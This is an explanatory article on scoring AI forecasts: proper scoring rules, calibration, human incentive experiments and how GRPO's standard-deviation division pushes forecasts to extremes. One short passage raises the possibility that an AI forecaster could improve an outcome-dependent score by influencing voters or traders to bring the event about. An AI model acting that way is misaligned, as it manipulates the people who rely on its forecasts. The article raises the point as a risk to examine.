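# Do stakes matter when eliciting probabilities from AI systems?

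## What a probability forecast is and how a forecaster can have a stake

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Weather services publish these forecasts, and bettors, insurers and intelligence analysts use them. Researchers now also ask for them from large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A *forecaster* is the person or AI system that reports the probability. A *stake* is anything the forecaster gains or loses depending on how its forecast compares with what happens. A meteorologist whose bonus depends on accuracy has a stake, and so, in a looser sense, does an AI system that trades on its own predictions.

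The best AI forecasters have roughly caught up with skilled people. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. On another test, ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute found in July 2026 that AI agents were probably level with skilled humans (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters match or beat the top humans on traditional questions.

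### How a question resolves and how a model answers it

To score a forecast, we must be able to tell afterwards whether the event happened. A forecasting question therefore comes with a resolution rule, which states what will settle it and by when. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, give an example dated July 1, 2026, which asks whether the first official estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The question resolved when the Office for National Statistics released the figure on August 13. The quarter was already over on July 1, but a forecast still made sense because the estimate was not yet public.

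The wording of the rule can matter as much as the event. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes a question on whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before March 1, 2026. Only a written agreement signed by both governments counts, so an informal understanding or a pause declared by one side does not. A forecaster who expects the fighting to stop without a signed agreement should therefore give a low probability.

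In the simplest set-up, a language model answers a single prompt. Turtel and colleagues gave their model the question, the date, the resolution criteria and summaries of recent news articles. They told it to think and then write one number between 0.0 and 1.0 in a marked place for a program to extract. Most earlier work also takes the forecast from the model's own words, according to *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), so "I estimate a 20% chance" counts as 0.2. The probability is therefore generated text, like the rest of the answer. Because the model picks its words partly at random, it can give a different number when asked the same question again. Turtel and colleagues asked each question five times and scored all five answers.

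More elaborate systems let the model look things up before it forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern as a loop in which the model chooses an action, such as a search or a calculation, reads the result, and repeats until it commits to a forecast. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested could make up to 100 such tool calls per question, and a filter blocked anything published after the forecast date.

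### Two scores, worked by hand

Two models that give 0.55 and 0.95 to the same event both lean towards yes, as Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, point out, yet they have made very different forecasts. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score and keeps that difference. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $y$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

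$$\text{Brier} = (p - y)^2$$

A lower score is better, so the score carries a minus sign when it serves as a reward. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher (closer to zero) is better. A forecast of 70% for snow earns ln 0.7 = −0.357 if it snows and ln 0.3 = −1.204 if it does not. Both scores are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes.

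The table scores ten forecasts both ways. Each forecast gives the probability that a different invented stock will end the week above its Monday price. The forecasts and outcomes come from the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* (2021).

| Stock | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOL | 0.28 | 0 | 0.078 | −0.329 |
| KHCP | 0.73 | 1 | 0.073 | −0.315 |
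| THDM | 0.89 | 1 | 0.012 | −0.117 |
| NHS | 0.54 | 1 | 0.212 | −0.616 |
| SWGL | 0.83 | 0 | 0.689 | −1.772 |
| NUZJ | 0.60 | 0 | 0.360 | −0.916 |
| BGB | 0.54 | 0 | 0.292 | −0.777 |
| ULAD | 0.09 | 0 | 0.008 | −0.094 |
| ESL | 0.33 | 1 | 0.449 | −1.109 |
| RODX | 0.93 | 1 | 0.005 | −0.073 |
| **Average** | | | **0.218** | **−0.612** |

One confident mistake, on SWGL, accounts for almost a third of the total Brier score. The forecaster in the table has no skill, because the library's author drew both columns from a random number generator. Such forecasts average a Brier score of 0.333 over many questions. The forecaster seems to have a little skill here because answering 0.5 every time would have averaged 0.25 on the Brier score and −0.693 on the log score. Ten questions are far too few to tell skill from luck.

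Older Brier scores may need to be halved before they are compared with modern ones. The original article, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every score. Its ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the scale in use today.

### Calibration and accuracy

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, illustrate it with a neural network that examines tumours: if the network is calibrated, then among the cases to which it gives 40%, 40% are malignant. To measure this on real data, researchers usually sort forecasts into bins, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. The expected calibration error is the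 average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of forecasts in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{average forecast in } b - \text{share of yes in } b\bigr|$$

For the ten stock forecasts, it is 0.278 with ten bins and 0.136 with two (above and below one half). With so few forecasts, most of the ten bins hold only one. A single event either happens or does not, so the gap is large regardless of what the forecaster knew.

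A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know almost nothing. Of the 965 test questions that Turtel and colleagues used, 28.5% resolved to yes. Suppose a forecaster answers 28.5% to every one of them. It has used only one number, events with that number happened 28.5% of the time, and its expected calibration error is zero. Its Brier score follows from the two cases. The questions that resolved to yes cost (1 − 0.285)² = 0.511 each and the others cost 0.285² = 0.081 each, so the average is

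$$0.285 \times 0.511 + 0.715 \times 0.081 \approx 0.204.$$

On the same questions, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had a Brier score of 0.186 and a calibration error of 0.110 before Turtel and colleagues trained it to forecast. The constant answer is therefore much better calibrated than the model but has a worse Brier score. It also gives a ceasefire in Ukraine, an election in Portugal and a jump in American inflation the same chance, so it can't help anyone decide which of them to prepare for.

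A forecaster can't know the exact base rate of a set of future questions (the overall share that resolve yes), but can usually get a fair estimate from past questions. The base rate in the training questions was 27.0%, and a forecaster that gave this number for every test question would still score 0.204, with a calibration error of only 0.015. A constant forecast is therefore a good baseline. Li and colleagues used one on questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. It scored about 0.216 on questions that resolved after June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, given only the question, scored between 0.183 and 0.192, so reading the question improved their scores by about 0.03.

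A formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 splits the Brier score into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for telling apart events with different chances, plus a term that depends only on the share of events that happen. The penalty and the credit are both zero for the constant base-rate forecast, so its score of 0.204 is just the last term. *Calibeating* (2022) describes two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One announces 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones, and the other announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25.

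Current models can also be similarly accurate but differ in calibration. In tests that Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar Brier scores, about 0.173 and 0.181, but their calibration errors were 0.058 and 0.110. The difference in calibration matters to someone who wants to weigh a probability against the consequences of a decision.

Paying a forecaster for low calibration error would be a mistake, though. Hartline and colleagues prove that under the calibration measures in use before theirs, a forecaster can replace all its forecasts with their average without increasing its measured error. In the stock table, writing 0.576 on every line would cut the ten-bin calibration error from 0.278 to 0.076 but worsen the Brier score from 0.218 to 0.256.

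### Training rewards, promises in the prompt, and real money

An AI forecaster can have a stake in three quite different senses, and each acts on something different.

One kind of stake is a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, and a formula gives each one a reward. An algorithm then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses, to make answers like the better-rewarded ones more likely. Suppose the model answers 0.8 and 0.4 to a question that resolved to yes. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the rewards are −0.04 and −0.36, with an average of −0.20. The answer of 0.8 is 0.16 above the average, so the update makes the reasoning behind it more likely. The answer of 0.4 is 0.16 below the average, so it becomes less likely. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B in essentially this way,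 with eight answers per question. The update changes the weights whether or not the model wants a reward, and the change lasts after training ends.

A payoff can also appear in the prompt, as when a user writes that the model will receive 100 dollars for an accurate forecast. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it can affect the answer only through how the model has already learned to respond to such text. A person offered the same money can usually spend it, but a model typically receives nothing and may not value money even if it were paid.

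Evidence from other tasks suggests that offers of this kind often do nothing. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and found no detectable effect of promising money for correct answers. The models were already perfect at addition, but they averaged only 25% on sudoku, so a lack of room to improve cannot be the whole explanation. Money may be the wrong reward. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first asked seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or another. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Blind language-model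 judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the wording of a prompt can change how well a model works, but a promised reward may be the wrong thing to include. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a study of how models choose between gambles, tries payoffs that might matter more to a model, such as extra GPU cores (computing hardware) for future tasks. Belotti and colleagues and Zhou and Ackerman measured the quality of finished work, so their results don't show whether such offers improve stated probabilities.

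Finally, a forecaster can gain or lose something real when its forecasts are used. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, a contract typically pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a buyer at 60 cents gains 40 cents or loses 60. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), AI agents research events and buy contracts on both markets. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, repeats a startup founder's account of an AI forecaster that turned 35 dollars into 2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

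A rising balance does not by itself change the model's weights. It can affect the model if the operator includes it in the next prompt, or if a company trains the next version on trading results. It also affects which forecasters stay in use, because people keep the systems that make money and drop the ones that lose it. The balance matters directly to the owner, who values money and may have other reasons to care how the event turns out.

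Brier wrote in 1950 that "the verification scheme should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He was worried about hedging, where forecasters state a probability they don't believe because it will score better. He had weather forecasters in mind, who could not affect the weather. But an AI system whose forecasts reach voters, traders or ministers might be able to change what those people do. It could then improve a score that depends on the outcome either by predicting the outcome or by helping to bring it about. For any stake, there are therefore two questions: does it improve the stated probabilities, and does it also reward the forecaster for influencing the event?

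## Proper scoring rules: the shape and the size of the reward

A stake gives a forecaster a reason to be honest only if honesty pays best, and that depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ and reports $p$. Write $S(p,1)$ for its reward if the event happens and $S(p,0)$ for its reward if it does not. Given its belief, its expected reward is

$$q\,S(p,1) + (1-q)\,S(p,0).$$

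The rule is proper if, whatever $q$ is, no report has a higher expected reward than $p = q$. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea at least to 1952 and the word "proper" to a 1968 article by Winkler and Murphy.

### Honest reports under the Brier and log scores

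With the negative Brier score as the reward, the forecaster expects

$$-q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2.$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the report $p$ is $2q(1-p) - 2(1-q)p$, which simplifies to $2(q-p)$. It is positive when the report is below the belief $q$ and negative when it is above, so the expected reward peaks at $p = q$. The expected reward can also be written as $-(p-q)^2 - q(1-q)$. Only the first term depends on the report, so a forecaster who believes 60% loses 0.01 in expected reward by reporting 70% and 0.16 by reporting 100%.

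For the log score the expected reward is $q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{q}{p} - \frac{1-q}{1-p} = \frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so the slope again changes sign exactly at $p = q$. But reporting 100% on a belief of 60% now has an expected reward of minus infinity, because there is a 40% chance of an outcome that the report gave zero probability.

A reasonable-looking rule can easily fail this test. A linear score, for example, pays $p$ if the event happens and $1-p$ if it does not, where $p$ is the reported probability. A forecaster who believes the event has a 60% chance expects a reward of $0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$, which rises with $p$ and is highest at a report of 100%. The table gives this forecaster's expected rewards under all three rules.

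| Report | Negative Brier score | Log score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 60% | **−0.24** | **−0.673** | 0.52 |
| 80% | −0.28 | −0.778 | 0.56 |
| 100% | −0.40 | −∞ | **0.60** |

Under the linear score, a forecaster does best by reporting 100% for any event it thinks is more than 50% likely and 0% for any event it thinks is less than 50% likely. It would report 100% for events it rates at 60%, and those events would happen six times in ten. Raising the stake would only give it a stronger reason to exaggerate.

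Counting correct calls, which gives the forecaster one point whenever the outcome it rated more likely happens, has a milder flaw. Gneiting and Raftery list this rule as proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster that believes an outcome is 60% likely expects 0.6 points whether it reports 60%, 51% or 99%, so it has no reason to be precise.

### Proper scores as convex curves

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and they all have the same structure. Let $G(q)$ be the expected reward of a forecaster who believes $q$ and reports it honestly. For the negative Brier score, $G(q) = -q(1-q)$, a curve that is zero at both ends and dips to −0.25 in the middle. Such a curve is convex: a straight line between any two of its points lies above it. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits the general result to McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971. Leaving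 aside some technical conditions about infinite scores, a rule for a yes-or-no event is strictly proper exactly when there is a strictly convex $G$ such that

$$S(p,1) = G(p) + (1-p)\,G'(p), \qquad S(p,0) = G(p) - p\,G'(p),$$

where $G'$ is the slope of the curve.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the formula with a picture of the tangent to the curve at the reported probability. The tangent's height at 1 is the reward if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the reward if it doesn't. At a report of 0.4, the Brier curve has height −0.24 and slope −0.2, so the tangent reaches −0.36 at 1 and −0.16 at 0. These match the Brier rewards for a 40% forecast.

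The picture also contains the proof. A forecaster who believes $q$ but reports $p$ expects a reward equal to the height at $q$ of the tangent drawn at $p$. A strictly convex curve lies above its tangents everywhere except where they touch it, so the honest report is best. Conversely, any proper rule gives a convex curve. For each fixed report, the expected reward is a straight line in $q$. Under a proper rule, the honest report earns the highest expected reward at every $q$, so the curve of honest rewards is the upper edge of these lines, which is convex.

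The gap between the curve and the tangent is the expected score lost by misreporting, so precision matters most where the curve bends most sharply. Gneiting and Raftery use a 1989 result by Schervish to connect this to the people who use forecasts. Each user takes some precaution when the forecast passes a personal threshold. One might put up flood barriers at 5%, another at 50%. A proper score adds up the losses of such users from acting needlessly or failing to act. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. The log score gives a threshold $t$ the weight $1/(t(1-t))$, so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

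Convexity also means that an honest forecaster expects a higher reward on more predictable events. The expected Brier reward is −0.25 for an event with a 50% chance, −0.09 at 90% and zero for a certainty. For the log score, the corresponding values are −0.693, −0.325 and zero. This difference is harmless as long as the forecaster can't choose or change the events.

A proper scoring rule can distort behavior when the forecaster can influence the event. *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation* (2025) describes a person who answers a multiple-choice question and then states the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose the second task pays 10 dollars times one minus the Brier score. Someone who picks the best option, with a 50% chance of being right, expects 7.50 dollars from this task. Someone who picks an option they know is wrong can report 0% and collect 10 dollars. If a correct answer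 is itself worth less than 5 dollars, answering wrong on purpose pays more on average, even though the stated probability is honest.

Adding to the reward an amount that depends only on the outcome can reverse this preference but cannot remove it. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* notes that such an addition leaves the best report unchanged. If we add a bonus of 1 to the Brier reward whenever the event happens, the honest forecaster's expected reward becomes $q - q(1-q) = q^2$, so it would now prefer the event to happen. But any such addition only adds a straight line to $G$, which therefore stays strictly convex. No strictly proper rule can therefore leave a forecaster indifferent to how likely the event is.

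### What a larger stake changes

Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant multiplies the expected reward of every report by the same amount, so the best report doesn't change. A forecaster that cares only about its average winnings should give the same probability for one dollar as for a million. Misreporting does cost more at higher stakes. A forecaster that believes 60% but reports 70% loses one cent on average when a Brier point is worth a dollar, and 10,000 dollars when it is worth a million.

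But the multiplier must not depend on the outcome. Meteorologists often report skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For a single event with a reference forecast of 20%, the skill score is $1 - (p-y)^2/(0.2-y)^2$, which divides the forecaster's squared error by 0.64 if the event happens and by 0.04 if it does not. The same squared error therefore counts 16 times as much when the event does not happen, and a forecaster who believes 50% does best by reporting about 6%. The distortion fades when the score covers many independent forecasts.

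#### Effort

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report her belief honestly, but she can often improve that belief by working, and the size of the reward affects whether she does. Suppose an analyst thinks an event has a 50% chance, and reading a long file will move this to 90% or 10%, each equally likely. Reading it would raise her expected Brier reward from −0.25 to −0.09. If a Brier point is worth $C$ dollars, the file is worth $0.16C$ dollars to her. If reading it takes 20 dollars' worth of her time, she will read it only when $C$ is above 125. She will then honestly report 90% or 10%, whereas with a smaller stake she will honestly report 50%. Her forecasts are calibrated either way, but the larger stake makes them more informative.

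The shape of the rule also affects how much she gains from reading the file. A rule that pays one unit for a correct call would raise her expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4. The Brier rule, shifted so that it also pays between 0 and 1, would raise it by only 0.16. For the same maximum payment, the cruder rule gives her more reason to read the file but is worse at eliciting a precise probability afterwards. Alistair Wilson (2024) argues in *Costly Beliefs in Elicitation* that strong marginal incentives are essential when forming an accurate belief takes effort.

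#### Risk aversion

A forecaster may also dislike risk, in which case money no longer measures what it is trying to maximise. Suppose a payment of $w$ dollars has utility $-e^{-w/100}$. This function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Someone with this utility would accept about 38 dollars for certain in place of an even chance of 100 dollars. Pay this person $C$ dollars times one minus the Brier score. Setting the derivative of expected utility to zero gives

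$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{(C/100)(2p-1)}.$$

If the report is above one half, the exponential is greater than 1, so the odds in the report must be smaller than the odds in the belief. If the report is below one half, the reverse holds. The report is therefore closer to 50% than the belief is, and the gap widens as the stake grows. If this forecaster believes 80%, they report 79% when $C$ is 10 dollars, 72% when it is 100 and 56% when it is 1,000.

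Economists can keep risk attitudes from distorting reports by paying people in chances of winning a fixed prize. Under Hossain and Okui's binarized scoring rule, a better score gives a higher chance of winning, say, 8 dollars. Because only two payments are possible, the curvature of utility between them doesn't matter, and anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report honestly.

### What payment does to people's reports

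The binarized rule is sound in theory. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to it as the theory predicts. They showed students in Pittsburgh a red urn and a blue urn, stated the chance that a random draw would select the red one (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%), and asked how likely it was that the red urn had been selected. The correct answer was on the screen, so any other answer counted as a false report. They told every participant that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning $8, but varied how much else they told each group of about 60 people about the payment.

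| What participants learned about the payment | False reports, all questions | Stated chance 50% | Other chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the rule | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

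Full information about the incentives doubled the rate of false reports, and most of the extra errors were shifted towards 50%. On questions where the stated chance was not 50%, 28.3% of reports in the fully informed group were false and shifted this way, against 5.8% in the group without details. Another group started without details and saw its chances of winning only after each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

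The payoffs suggest why participants misreported. A participant who knows that the chance of red is 80% and reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% makes the chances 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. The participant gives up one percentage point, worth eight cents, for a much better chance of winning if the urn is blue. Reporting 50% gives a 75% chance of winning with either urn, and some participants said in the exit survey that they chose it for that reason. Ordinary risk aversion does not seem to explain the misreporting, because separate measures of participants' risk attitudes did not predict who misreported. The calculator helped, so part of the problem was that people did not combine the two chances correctly.

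To check that the incentives were responsible, Danz and colleagues removed the forecasting question. They asked 162 people to choose among the same pairs of lottery tickets, with a known chance that the red ticket would count. Most failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning, and they again leaned towards pairs with similar chances on both tickets. An online rerun with the ordinary quadratic rule, which is the Brier score paid in money, gave a similar result, with 39.2% false reports with full information and 25.6% without.

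The bias can hide real differences in what people believe. In a further experiment, students did sums and then stated their chances of coming first in a group of four. When students were not given details of the payment, men rated their chances 15 percentage points higher than women with similar results did. When they were given the details, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original urn data and also found the pull towards the centre. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), a review by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes more broadly that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

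All the urn groups played for the same 8 dollars, so the experiment compares explained with unexplained incentives, not large stakes with small ones or paid with unpaid reports. Effort also couldn't improve answers on the main task. Participants did make harder guesses after seeing balls drawn from the urn, and the fully informed group was again more likely to answer exactly 50%. When the correct answer was some way from both the centre and the extremes, it did so in 11.6% of cases, against 2.9%.

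The evidence on whether paying people at all improves their answers is mixed. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones. A meta-analysis by Yechiam and Zeif (2023), *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments*, covers 3,276 participants and one error, rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone (for example, rating an earthquake that causes a flood as more likely than a flood). Most of the individual studies found no significant effect of payment, but the pooled results show a small one. Payment multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.40, which would raise a success rate of 30% to 37.5%. The size of the payment made no detectable difference.

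The benefit appears larger where people would otherwise answer carelessly. Rholes, Wabitsch and colleagues (2024) paid people for accurate inflation forecasts, which the major surveys don't do. Payment increased effort, cut the usual upward bias by 3.4 percentage points and reduced disagreement by a third. But in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, circulated in early 2026, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared an unpaid question with two paid methods, the binarized rule and another incentive-compatible method. Both paid methods took participants more time and effort without clearly improving accuracy, and the binarized rule produced larger errors than the unpaid question.

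These results fit together fairly well if payment both motivates people to think or look something up and gives them a payoff table to respond to. The motivation helps when they wouldn't have bothered otherwise, but the table hurts when it is complicated and honesty pays only slightly more than hedging. Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions, such as whether a probability is above 30%, so that a wrong answer can cost more.

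### Which of these effects an AI could share

Propriety carries over to AI systems most directly, because it depends only on the formula and holds for any system that maximises expected reward. A language model trained on the linear score would be pushed towards 0% and 100%, just as a person would. As Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, language models already learn from a proper score in their basic training on text, where the usual objective is the log score of the model's predictions. But the proofs only show which report has the highest expected reward, and a real training run may not reach it. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model with five different strictly proper rules and got five forecasters with different calibration. The scale of the reward can also matter in training, because it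 can change the size of the updates.

A larger stake can make an AI put in more effort only if something discourages effort, such as a penalty for searches or long reasoning. Suppose a developer deducts 0.01 from the reward for each search a model makes. Information that improves the expected Brier score by 0.16 is then worth up to 16 searches, and doubling the weight on the score makes it worth up to 32.

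Human risk aversion has no automatic counterpart in AI models. Standard reinforcement learning favours answers with a higher average reward, so it gives a model no reason to shade its forecasts towards 50%. A model might still hedge if a developer applied a concave function to the score, or if it had to avoid losing its trading balance. People also tend to hedge when they can see a payoff table. Experiments on students can't show whether a model that learned from human writing would do the same when a prompt spells out the payoffs, or would calculate the best report and give that.

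## Training language models with proper scoring rules

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report has the highest expected reward. But in training, the reward for each question is calculated from whether the event happened, not from the expected reward, so the model has to learn to give good probabilities from thousands of single outcomes.

### From one outcome to an update

Turtel and colleagues used a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method described earlier, in which a model answers a resolved question several times and the better-scoring answers become more likely. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average. Only the final probability is scored, but training uses the advantage to make the whole answer, including the reasoning, more or less likely.

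Suppose a model gives four forecasts for the same event, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and events like it happen 70% of the time. If the event happens, the forecasts' negative Brier scores are −0.16, −0.09, −0.04 and −0.01, which average −0.075. The 90% forecast scores 0.065 above that average, so its advantage is 0.065. The table gives each forecast's advantage under both outcomes, and its average advantage when the event has a 70% chance. The last column is for standard GRPO, which adds a further step.

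| Forecast | Advantage if yes | Advantage if no | Average advantage | Average in standard GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | **+0.015** | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | **+0.38** |

The honest forecast of 70% never scores highest in its group. If the event happens, the update reinforces the 90% forecast most, and if it doesn't, the 60% forecast. The honest forecast scores best only on average, because the 90% forecast gains little when it is right and loses a lot when it is wrong. The method therefore needs many questions. Training on the same questions too often is risky, probably because the model starts to learn how they resolved. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% after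 enough passes through the data, and suggests stopping training early.

Subtracting the group average doesn't change which forecast is best, because it shrinks every forecast's expected advantage by the same factor. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that with $G$ answers in a group, the expected advantage is $(G-1)/G$ times its correct value.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

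Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how far apart they are. This cancels the effect of the stake's size. If a Brier point is worth 1,000 instead of 1, the advantages and the standard deviation both grow a thousandfold, so their ratio stays the same. The division also means that a group whose forecasts range from 70% to 71% produces about as large an update as one whose forecasts range from 10% to 90%.

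Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a proper rule improper. In the group above, the standard deviation is 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't, so the division shrinks the penalties for a miss by a factor of about three relative to the gains from a hit. Training then reinforces the 90% forecast most and makes the honest forecast slightly less likely (last column of the table).

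*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has only two answers, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The forecast closer to the outcome wins by the same margin, however much closer it is. If an event has a 70% chance, the higher forecast wins 70% of the time, so the best report is 100%, as it was under the linear score.

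Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, work out what the distorted update aims at when groups are large. Let $q$ be the true chance of the event, and let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ be the standard deviations of the rewards if it happens and if it doesn't. For a yes-or-no question, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the update acts as if the chance were

$$\tilde q = \frac{q/\sigma_1}{q/\sigma_1 + (1-q)/\sigma_0}.$$

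For the four forecasts above, this gives 87% instead of 70%.

The error then feeds on itself. Suppose the model's forecasts cluster closely around some value $p$. Under any smooth, strictly proper rule, a slightly higher report raises the reward in proportion to $1-p$ if the event happens and lowers it in proportion to $p$ if it doesn't. The ratio $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ is therefore about $p/(1-p)$, and the formula becomes

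$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The update moves the model's odds towards the true odds multiplied by its current odds. If an event has a 70% chance and the model's forecast is also 70%, the update pushes the forecast towards 84%. Once the forecast reaches 84%, the target becomes 93%. Forecasts therefore climb towards 100% for any event with a chance above one half and fall towards zero for less likely events.

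Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a simulation. They made up 20 categories of question, each with its own true chance, and had a tiny model choose among probabilities from 1% to 99%. With the division, the model ended at 99% for every category with a chance above one half and at 1% for the rest. The calibration error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. They then trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, with the log score to predict whether turning down a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was nearly the same (67% and 68%), so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

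Ye and colleagues ran the same comparison in 2026 on GLM-4.5-Air, a larger open-weight model, with questions about real events. Whether the reward was the Brier score or the log score, the division made the forecasts worse on both scores, mainly because calibration was poorer. Accuracy again stayed about the same.

These experiments are the best available test of whether propriety itself matters in training, because the model, the questions and the nominal scoring rule stay the same while the division changes which report has the highest expected reward. Calibration is far worse with the division, at least for the two models tested.

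### Five proper rules on the same model

Turtel and colleagues left out the division and asked whether it matters which proper scoring rule is used. They trained GPT-OSS-120B separately with five such rules on 7,076 questions drawn from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, then tested the resulting models on 965 other questions. The data, the number of training steps (200) and the other settings were the same for every rule.

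The five rewards were the log score, the negative Brier score, the spherical score, and two scores called Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). The spherical score divides the probability $p$ given to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$. Unlike the Brier score, the two Beta scores do not weight all decision thresholds equally. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low thresholds, peaking at 12.5%. Beta(8,8) concentrates on thresholds near 50% and gives a threshold of 10% less than a thousandth of the weight it gives one of 50%.

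| Reward in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Log score | Ranking | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | −0.559 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | **0.043** | **−0.513** | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | **0.165** | 0.057 | −0.519 | **0.751** | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | −0.527 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | −0.522 | 0.737 | 790 |
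| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | −0.554 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

The ranking column gives the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

All five rewards improved the forecasts. With the Brier reward, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement in Brier score runs from 0.012 to 0.031. The constant base-rate forecast scored 0.204 on these questions, and training roughly doubled the model's lead over it, from 0.018 to 0.039. The constant forecast was still better calibrated than any of the trained models.

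Beta(8,8) did worst, perhaps because its weighting makes the reward nearly the same whether a forecaster answers, for example, 3% or 12%. Good forecasters often have to choose between such numbers on this test, since only 28.5% of the questions resolved to yes.

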